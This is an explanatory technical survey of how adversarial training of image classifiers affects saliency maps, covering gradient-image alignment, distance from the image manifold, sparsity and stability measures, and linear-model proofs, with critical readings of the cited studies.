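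$$z_k(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x z_k(x) + \beta_k(x), \qquad \beta_k(x) = \sum_m b_m\,\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial b_m}$$

The network z = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 12 at the image (3, 4). This is the sum of 14, the inner product of the gradient (2, 2) with the image, and −2, the bias of −1 times the output's derivative with respect to it, which is 2. The output can also be split this way in networks with pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values inside the network), including ResNet-50.

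The distance to a network's decision boundary has no simple formula, so Etmann and colleagues approximate it by treating the logits as linear around the image. If i is the predicted class, the linearised robustness is

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j\ne i}\frac{z_i(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_i(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

This is exact if the linear region around the image extends as far as the boundary. In practice it usually doesn't. Let j now be the rival class that gives the minimum, and write g† for the difference of the two gradients and β† for the difference of the two bias parts. Putting the decomposition into the numerator gives

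$$\tilde\rho(x) = \left|\frac{x\cdot g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} + \frac{\beta^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}\right| \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

where α† is the alignment of the image with g†. Adding the same function to every logit, which can make logit maps meaningless, leaves g† unchanged. However, the main measure used by Etmann and colleagues is the alignment α with g, the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone. Moving from g† to g adds another error term:

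$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}-\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

The added term is small when the map for the predicted class points in nearly the same direction as the map for the difference between that class and its closest rival. If both error terms are small, a robust network must have an aligned gradient, but if they are large, the bound barely constrains the alignment. Etmann and colleagues therefore use the bound to explain where the link between robustness and alignment can fail, rather than to prove that the link holds.

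### Double backpropagation

To test the link, Etmann and colleagues trained families of networks that differed mainly in robustness. Instead of adversarial training, they used Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. This method, called double backpropagation, goes back to Drucker and Le Cun (1992). An ordinary training step makes one backward pass to find how each weight affects the loss. Double backpropagation computes the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, calculates the penalty from it, and then differentiates that entire calculation to find how each weight affects the penalty. The penalty's strength λ controls how robust the network becomes.

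The extra pass takes a lot of computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for standard training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids double backpropagation by estimating the penalty from how much the loss changes between nearby inputs (finite differences). Robust ImageNet classifiers trained this way took only 50% longer to train than standard ones.

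ReLU networks are also hard to train this way because their gradients jump between linear regions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a strong penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the network reached only 16.9% accuracy on clean images and 6.8% under attack. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the same recipe gave 60.3% and 30.0%, close to the results of adversarial training. The ImageNet networks of Etmann and colleagues used ReLUs, so they may have been less robust than adversarially trained ones.

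### Median alignment rises with median robustness

For MNIST, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 small convolutional networks, with λ ranging from 10 to 180,000. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 for 35 epochs at each of several strengths between 10⁴ and 10⁷. They then attacked each network on 1,000 validation images to estimate its robustness. One attack searched along the loss gradient for the nearest misclassified point, another was ℓ2-bounded PGD, and the third was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a more elaborate optimisation to find the closest adversarial example. They also computed the linearised robustness.

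On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness for every robustness estimate, and more than proportionally. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. On both datasets, the linearised robustness of individual images closely tracked the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The linear approximation was therefore good enough for this purpose, even though the linear regions are too small to justify it exactly.

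To explain the difference between the datasets, Etmann and colleagues measured how much of the score difference z_i − z_j comes from the part without biases, x·g†, by dividing the median size of x·g† by the median size of the whole difference. On ImageNet, the ratio rose from about 40% in the least robust network to almost 100% in the most robust. (A sentence in the paper attributes this rise to MNIST, but the figure's caption and the labelled charts in the conference slides show that it belongs to ImageNet.) On MNIST, the ratio stayed near 100% until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4, then fell below 50%. The alignment levelled off at about the same point.

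Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the ImageNet networks towards the linear case, so alignment increases both because the networks are more robust and because alignment is more tightly linked to robustness. Consistent with this, the share of α† on the right-hand side of the bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. The MNIST networks were close to the linear case from the start, and their last gains in robustness seem to have come from larger bias terms, which don't improve alignment. The timing of the change on MNIST supports this account, but Etmann and colleagues present it as a conjecture and don't explain why the penalty should have opposite effects on the two datasets.

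### A rising median without a correlation

The theory concerns single images, so within one network the more robust images should also have higher alignment. This held on MNIST, but on ImageNet Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between robustness and alignment in any of their networks.

Median alignment can still rise with median robustness from one network to another when the two quantities are uncorrelated within each network. Suppose that one network's robustness on five images is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and that its signed alignment, which keeps the sign of the inner product, is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The alignments are the absolute values, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their correlation with robustness is zero. If robustness and signed alignment are both three times as large on every image for a second network, median robustness rises from 2 to 6 and median alignment from 1 to 3, while the correlation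 within each network stays at zero.

Similarly, on ImageNet the signed values had a median of about zero, so the median alignment measured how widely they spread around zero. More robust networks had a wider spread. The gradient's inner product with the photograph was about as likely to be negative as positive, so "resemblance" here includes resemblance to a photographic negative.

This weakens the explanation considerably. A wider spread could arise without any gradient matching its own photograph. Photographs are mostly broad areas of similar brightness, and a smooth pattern will overlap with such areas by chance more than fine speckle of the same norm does. If robust training merely made gradients smoother, the median alignment would rise even without an image-by-image correlation. A useful control would be to compute each gradient's alignment with the wrong photograph. If robust training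 raised that alignment just as much, the measure would be detecting smoothness.

### What alignment misses

Alignment also depends on how the image is stored. Subtracting 3.5 from both pixels of the image (3, 4), a common kind of preprocessing, changes it to (−0.5, 0.5). If we adjust the biases so that the three linear classifiers behave exactly as before, their distances to the boundary are still 5, 4.8 and 0, but their alignments become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The least robust classifier now has the highest alignment, although its decisions and map haven't changed. Rescaling all the pixels multiplies every alignment by the same factor, so values from differently scaled datasets aren't comparable.

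Black regions cause a different problem, because a pixel with value zero adds nothing to the inner product, whatever its gradient. On MNIST the background is zero, and a good explanation of why a digit is a 3 might highlight the empty places where extra strokes would turn it into an 8. Highlighting those pixels lowers the alignment, since it lengthens the gradient without changing the inner product. For the image (3, 4, 0), the gradient (3, 4, 0) has an alignment of 5, whereas (3, 4, 5) has an alignment of about 3.5.

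A method that ignored the network and returned the photograph would achieve the highest possible alignment on every image. Guided backpropagation comes close to doing this. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, though they expect the two to rise together for most kinds of images when alignment increases in the regions that distinguish the classes. Alignment doesn't measure whether the increase occurred in those regions.

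### Comparing the gradient with edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the gradient with the image's edges instead of its pixel values. Their edge measure adds up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically, so subtracting a constant from the image doesn't change it. For each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images, they correlated the logarithms of this measure and the saliency map, pixel by pixel. The networks were Swin transformers, and their accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

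| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Mean correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.1 | +0.56 |
| Edge matching | 76.8 | 35.0 | +0.61 |

The correlation is stronger evidence than the rise in median alignment. It is computed within each image, and its standard deviation across images was about 0.15, so it must have been positive for the great majority of images in the robust networks and negative for the great majority in the standard one. The gradient penalty and adversarial training gave almost identical correlations, so it matters less that Etmann and colleagues studied only penalised networks.

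The negative correlation for the standard network is surprising. Its gradient was largest in the flat parts of the image, whereas a gradient that traced the edges under evenly spread noise should give a weak positive correlation. At least for this transformer, robust training therefore did more than remove noise from a map that already followed the edges.

For the edge-matching row, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether resemblance to the image produces robustness. They trained a network to make its logit gradients point in the same direction as the edge map, without penalising the gradients' length or using adversarial examples. It kept 35.0% accuracy under attack, about three fifths of what adversarial training achieved. They conclude that resemblance to the image can itself cause robustness. The experiment does show that training for resemblance produces some robustness, but the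 edge-matching objective could also have shortened the gradients indirectly. Matching the loss gradient or the saliency map to the edges did not give good results. The edge-matched network had the highest correlation in the table but was much less robust than the penalised and adversarially trained ones, so a network's robustness can't be inferred from how closely its saliency map follows the edges.

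### Distance from the image manifold

Kim and colleagues considered how attacks move an image relative to the image manifold, rather than comparing the gradient with the photograph. The manifold is the thin, curved part of the space of possible pixel grids that realistic images occupy. Most other grids look like static. An attack on a standard network typically adds something like static, which takes the image off the manifold. They hypothesised that attacks on robust networks keep the image closer to it, and that this is why those networks' gradients look meaningful.

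Nobody has an exact description of the manifold, so they approximated it with a VAE-GAN, a generative model with two main parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (10 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10), and the decoder redraws the image from that list. Since the list is too short to store arbitrary static, the decoder can draw only images similar to those it was trained on. The distance of an image x from the manifold is then the Euclidean length of what gets lost:

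$$d_\pi(x) = \|x-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2$$

The training images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), with pixel values between −1 and 1. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training budgets were 1, 2 and 4 in the ℓ2 norm or 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. For CIFAR-10, they were 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 in ℓ2 or 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 in ℓ∞. Every network was then attacked with 40 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 12. The ℓ2 norm was chosen because its steps keep the direction of the gradient.

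On all three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks. Adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks lay even closer and looked more natural.

Kim and colleagues treat the loss gradient as the difference between the original image and the adversarial one. This is true, up to scale, for a single small ℓ2 step, but not for 40 steps that may cover a distance of 12, several times the largest perturbation budget used in training. The experiment therefore shows where many gradient steps lead, much like the large perturbations that Tsipras and colleagues displayed, and is weaker evidence about the gradient at the original image. Kim and colleagues also dropped attacks that failed to change the prediction, so the comparison may use different images for different networks.

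Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the image manifold. They generated digits with a decoder that had only ten inputs, so they knew which changes to each digit would keep it on the manifold of generated digits. These directions form the tangent space. They projected the logit gradient onto that space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. A random direction would score about 0.1 on these images. The standard network averaged 0.31, and a network trained against ℓ2 attacks averaged 0.68. Adversarial training also raised the score on the other datasets they tested. Even at a score of 0.68, less than half of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space.

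A map isn't an explanation just because it lies on the manifold. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, although it has no connection to the network. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by removing pixels, instead of inferring it from the distance.

### The boundary-tilting conjecture

Kim and colleagues took their explanation for the shorter distances from *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). The data determine where the decision boundary must cross the manifold, but hardly constrain the angle. A boundary tilted until it runs close to the manifold can classify the data as well as a perpendicular one, but a small step off the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary.

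Tanay and Griffin give an example of a linear classifier on data whose variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the gradient from 9° to 81° away from the high-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data, but makes the classifier much less robust. For a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The tilted gradient also points mostly along the low-variance direction, which in a photograph would look like noise.

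Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes this tilt. Small perturbations can cross a tilted boundary, so training against them should make the boundary perpendicular to the manifold. Since the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, it would then point along the manifold, towards the other class.

They tested the idea on two elongated clouds of points in two dimensions, with 3,000 points per class. A small ReLU network trained in the standard way separated the clouds perfectly, but its boundary was tilted and its adversarial examples fell outside the data. Training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 reduced the tilt, and a budget of 0.5 reduced it further, so that the perturbations moved points towards the other cloud. The appendix lists the same mean for both classes and a covariance matrix that no distribution can have. These are presumably misprints, but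 nobody can rebuild the dataset from the printed values.

Kim and colleagues call this test a sanity check. It shows that adversarial training can remove a tilt in the simplest case, where the boundary can tilt in only one direction. An image classifier's boundary is curved and can tilt in thousands of directions.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, come closer to testing the mechanism on images. They prove that, for very small random noise, a network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the network is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. They also suggest why robust training would bring this about. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part off it:

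$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla^{\mathrm{on}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f\|^2$$

A network needs the part of the gradient along the image manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part reduces accuracy. The part off the manifold can shrink without affecting accuracy on the training images. So a penalty that treats all directions alike can still change the direction of the gradient, and therefore the rescaled picture.

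Srinivas and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As they trained ResNet-18 networks for more robustness, sensitivity to random changes off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. Training for still more robustness reduced both, and accuracy dropped steeply. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty produced the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that training must work this way. They also found that the gradients looked most like those of a generative model at an intermediate level of robustness. The steady improvement that Kim and colleagues saw with stronger attacks may therefore hold only over a limited range of attack budgets.

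## Measuring sparsity and stability

When a robust network's gradient is shown as a picture, most of the map is dark and a small share of the pixels stands out. Alignment and distance from the manifold don't measure this obvious property, which researchers call sparsity and compute from the map alone. They also compute stability, which is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly.

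### Three measures of sparsity

The simplest measure is thresholded sparsity, the share of the gradient's entries whose absolute value lies below a chosen threshold τ. It depends on the units of the gradient as well as on its pattern. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, depends only on the pattern. To compute it for a map with d entries, one sorts the absolute values from the smallest, v₍₁₎, to the largest, v₍d₎:

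$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\left(\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}\right)$$

A map whose entries all have the same size scores 0. A map with a single non-zero entry scores 1 − 1/d, which is practically 1 for a whole image. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute values with the Euclidean length, and runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d}-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

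For the concentrated four-pixel map (4, 0, 0, 0), the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are both 4, so their ratio is 1 and the Hoyer measure is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For the even map (4, −4, 4, −4), the norms are 16 and 8, so the ratio is 2 and the measure is 0. The table also includes the loss gradient from the earlier example and a copy of it divided by ten.

| Map | Share below τ = 0.5 | Gini index | Hoyer measure |
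|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −2, 2, −1) | 0% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1) | 100% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last two maps look identical after rescaling, but thresholded sparsity goes from none of the entries to all of them. The Gini index and the Hoyer measure stay the same because both use only ratios of entries. Adversarial training makes gradients smaller, so a threshold would make a robust network's map look sparser even if it were an exact copy of the standard network's at a tenth of the size.

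None of these measures depends on where the large entries are. Shuffling the pixels leaves every score unchanged, so the outline of a dog scores the same as equally bright specks scattered at random. For comparison, a pure-noise map the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with independent Gaussian entries, has a Gini index of about 0.41 and a Hoyer measure of about 0.21.

### How much sparser the maps become

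Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured the Gini index of integrated gradients on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two tabular datasets, Mushroom (telling edible from inedible species) and Spambase (detecting spam). They trained convolutional networks on the images and logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, on the tables. All the adversarial training used ℓ∞ perturbations.

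They compared adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation, the usual way to make a model sparse. ℓ1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to zero. The table gives the rise in the average Gini index over a standard model, followed by the loss of accuracy on clean data in percentage points.

| Dataset | ε | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 regularisation | Accuracy lost |
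|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as little or none. This is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but understates the loss on Fashion-MNIST, which was almost five points. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were similar for DeepSHAP, another attribution method, so they aren't specific to integrated gradients.

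Adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation did about equally well at making attributions sparse on tabular data, but ℓ1 regularisation achieved very little on images. In a linear model, a zero weight gives its input a zero attribution, so sparse weights mean sparse attributions. In a deep network, the gradient at one pixel adds up contributions along many paths, and removing some of them rarely makes the gradient zero. Adversarial training therefore probably does more than remove weights to make the maps sparser.

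Integrated gradients leaves little room for adversarial training to make maps sparser on images with black backgrounds, because it gives every black background pixel an attribution of zero whatever the network does. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.77 to 0.83 with integrated gradients, the same gain that Chalasani and colleagues found. With the plain gradient, the index rose from 0.54 to 0.74, a gain over three times as large. At 0.54, the standard network's plain gradient was only a little more concentrated than Gaussian noise.

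On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.53. However, the adversarially trained ImageNette network was not very robust, so it is a poor test of how robustness affects a map. With a budget of 1/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%, and it lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 70.8%.

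*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* used the Hoyer measure on much simpler networks, to match the case its theorem covers. These had one hidden layer of 4,096 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images as frogs or ships. The standard network's gradients had an average Hoyer measure of about 0.12, and adversarial training with a budget of about 15/255 raised it to 0.20. A closely related penalty, on how far the output can rise or fall within the budget, gave 0.22. Ordinary regularisation of the weights again did not raise the measure, as standard training with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) also gave about 0.12.

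The Hoyer measure doesn't depend on gradient size, so smaller gradients can't explain the rise from 0.12 to 0.20. The robust network's gradient was sparser than the standard network's, but it was not sparse, because it was only about as concentrated as Gaussian noise, which also scores roughly 0.20. The standard network's gradient was spread more evenly over the pixels than noise would be.

The same caution applies to large networks. The paper also plotted the sizes of the individual gradient entries of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet images, one standard and one adversarially trained with a budget of 1/255. The robust network's entries were concentrated much more closely around zero, but very few were exactly zero, as expected because each entry is a sum over many paths and such sums rarely cancel perfectly. Smaller gradients explain part of this concentration, since the plot shows raw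 sizes, but not all of it, because the Hoyer measure was also higher for the robust ImageNet networks. The dark background in a robust network's saliency map is therefore a region of low but nonzero sensitivity, and an attacker who changes many of its pixels at once may still affect the output.

### Stability under changes to the image

If a little noise changes the saliency map but not the prediction, it is hard to know which map to trust. But a stable map is not necessarily faithful to the network. An edge detector's output is very stable and explains nothing about the network. If noise does change the network's gradient, a map that changes with it is accurate.

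Bhusal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. For input-side stability, they add Gaussian noise to an image, keep only the noisy copies that the network assigns to the same class, and compare each copy's saliency map with the original's. They measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. On all three datasets, the standard network's maps were the least stable, and adversarial training improved their stability.

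Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found the same on full ImageNet, with better networks. They used standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly. They then ranked the pixels by gradient before and after adding the noise, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the standard networks' average must have been below 0.03, which means their two rankings were almost unrelated.

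Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's output. Bhusal and colleagues measure it by relative output stability (ROS), where a lower value is better:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\varepsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here φ is the saliency map, z is the list of logits, and x′ ranges over nearby images that the network assigns to the same class. The division inside the upper norm is entry by entry, so it gives each pixel's relative change. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. A high value means the map changed a lot while the logits hardly changed.

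Adversarial training made ROS worse in every case. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images that every network in the comparison classified correctly. The last column is for networks that also smooth their internal features.

| Dataset and map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
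| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

To explain how the two kinds of stability can part ways, Bhusal and colleagues analyse a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is now a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w·x)w, and between two images it can change by at most

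$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_s|H''(s)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

The map is stable when the weights are small and the function has little curvature. Adversarial training helps by reducing the model's sensitivity to its input, but it only trains the output to stay nearly constant around each image, and the slope of a nearly constant output can still change fast. For example, the function 0.01 sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03. The bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients jump, but their slopes can also change fast while their output stays nearly constant.

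A less worrying explanation for the higher ROS is that its denominator is the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 60% and its logits by 0.3, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 40% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 4, which is twice as bad even though the robust network's map is more stable.

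The numerator has a similar bias. A pixel whose gradient goes from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 3, and a map with many entries close to zero can have many such changes. Sparser maps can therefore score worse because of pixels too dark to see. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust networks' explanations can change noticeably when the prediction doesn't, but ROS alone can't establish this, and the SSIM results suggest the opposite. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much of the increase comes from the maps.

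### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to repair output-side stability by changing the architecture. A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter of a convolutional layer produces. After the first block of layers, they blurred each feature map slightly, let the network learn how to mix the blurred maps, and added the result to the original:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\left(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\right)$$

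A is the stack of feature maps, 𝒢 is a Gaussian blur over a 3 × 3 window, and the 1 × 1 convolution mixes the maps without mixing positions. They then trained the network adversarially as before. The idea is that rapid fluctuations in the early features cause rapid fluctuations in the gradient, so damping those in the features should make the gradient change more gradually.

Smoothing kept the Gini index within 0.01 of the adversarially trained network's and raised SSIM further, most clearly on ImageNette. It also lowered ROS in every row of the table. For the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training had raised ROS by 2.09, and smoothing reversed 1.35 of that increase. On CIFAR-10, it reversed only 0.01 of a 0.22 increase. Clean accuracy hardly changed on those two datasets but fell from 70.8% to 66.6% on ImageNette. Placing the smoothing block later in the network made ROS slightly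 worse on CIFAR-10.

Some of these differences are probably chance. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which gives all nine positions in the window equal weight. Their formula sets the Gaussian's standard deviation according to the image size, which gives about 34 pixels for a 224-pixel image. Such a Gaussian is flat to within 0.1% across a 3 × 3 window, so the two filters are nearly identical. Yet the plain gradient's ROS on ImageNette was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter. If retraining nearly the same network can shift ROS by 0.25, the 0.14 by which adversarial training worsened it on that dataset is weak evidence of a real effect.

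The increase on Fashion-MNIST is more convincing because the two filters gave 11.77 and 12.16, a much smaller gap than the 2.09 points that adversarial training had added. But with integrated gradients on the same dataset, the mean filter gave 10.18 and a median filter 11.94, both worse than adversarial training alone. All the smoothed networks were also adversarially trained, so the experiments don't show what smoothing would do for a standard network.

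Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps on a five-point scale, and the students rated the smoothed maps highest. For giving enough information to understand the decision, the maps scored 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. For making the students trust the classification, they scored 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. Some students complained that the adversarially trained networks' maps missed structure around the object. This is a drawback of sparsity, but it raises a map's Gini index. The students' ratings measure plausibility, and the higher trust would be misplaced if the maps were unfaithful.

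### Sensitivity to the settings of the method

A map can also change with the settings of the attribution method. Bansal and colleagues varied these settings for several methods on their four ImageNet networks. When they raised the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad from the usual 50 to as many as 800, the robust networks' maps stayed almost the same. Between 50 and 800 copies, the standard ResNet-50's map changed over five times as much as the robust one's. This makes sense, since averaging has less effect when the gradient varies little between noisy copies.

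More averaging also made the standard ResNet-50's map look more like the plain gradient of the robust ResNet-50, raising average SSIM by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. A viewer could take a cleaned-up map as a sign that the standard network relies on the same contours as the robust one, although the standard network's predictions haven't changed.

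Robust networks had a smaller advantage with Meaningful-Perturbation, a method that searches step by step for the smallest blur that removes the evidence for a class. Their maps were 1.4 times as consistent as standard networks' maps when Bansal and colleagues changed the number of steps, and 1.22 times as consistent when they changed the random starting point. The search settled after about 10 steps on a robust network, well below the default of 300. A larger blur radius made the standard ResNet-50's maps noisier but the robust one's smoother and more localised, so a comparison of the two networks could depend on an arbitrary choice of radius.

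Robust networks did not give consistently more stable maps with two methods that don't use gradients, Sliding-Patch and LIME. Sliding-Patch moves a square over the image and records how much the class probability drops at each position. Its maps depend heavily on the size of the square. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, and for a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares marked an area bigger than the ball. LIME hides random groups of small regions and credits each region with the average score when it is visible, so its map can change with the random seed alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust networks lost most of their advantage with these methods because adversarial training makes a network resist small changes to individual pixels, while the methods remove whole regions.

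## Mathematical accounts of the sparser gradient

In experiments, adversarial training usually concentrates a classifier's gradient in fewer pixels. Researchers have proved why this happens for linear models and, under more assumptions, for networks with one hidden layer. The explanation is that an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel a little, and so can cancel many weak clues at once. A classifier that has to withstand this attack does better with a few strong clues, so its gradient is large at only a few pixels.

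### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, so it is only weakly correlated with the label.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. The sign of the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 weak features has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

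An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from every feature. This moves the mean of the average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.8 (or from −1 to −0.8), so its sign stays the same.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy, average of weak features | Accuracy, strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
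| 0.2 | 0.1% | 95% |

Both classifiers are linear, so their gradients are their weights. The averaging classifier has the gradient (0, 1/900, …, 1/900), with a Gini index of 0.001. The robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, has the gradient (1, 0, …, 0), with a Gini index of 0.999. Each gradient accurately describes its own classifier. The robust classifier ignores 900 features that carry information about the label, so its gradient is zero on them.

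No combination of the features avoids this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, under an attack with a budget of at least 2η, a classifier's accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times its error rate on clean data. Here the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can keep at most 19% under attack. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of cases, and a very accurate classifier must follow the weak ones. The attack makes the weak features look the same as they would for the opposite label. Contradictions then occur in 95% of cases, and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. These contradictions are indistinguishable from those in clean data, so a classifier that gets the clean cases right will get most of the attacked ones wrong.

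### The worst-case loss of a linear model

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation of adversarial training has an exact solution. The classifier's margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Most losses have the form g(−y(w·x)), where g never decreases, so a smaller margin never means a smaller loss. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The dual norm is the largest change that a perturbation of size one can cause:

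$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

With a budget of ε, the attacker can therefore lower the margin by ε‖w‖\* and no further:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} g\big(-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_* - y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

As in the four-pixel example, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, for an ℓ∞ attacker and ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weight vector, for an ℓ2 attacker. The result is exact here because the margin is linear in the features.

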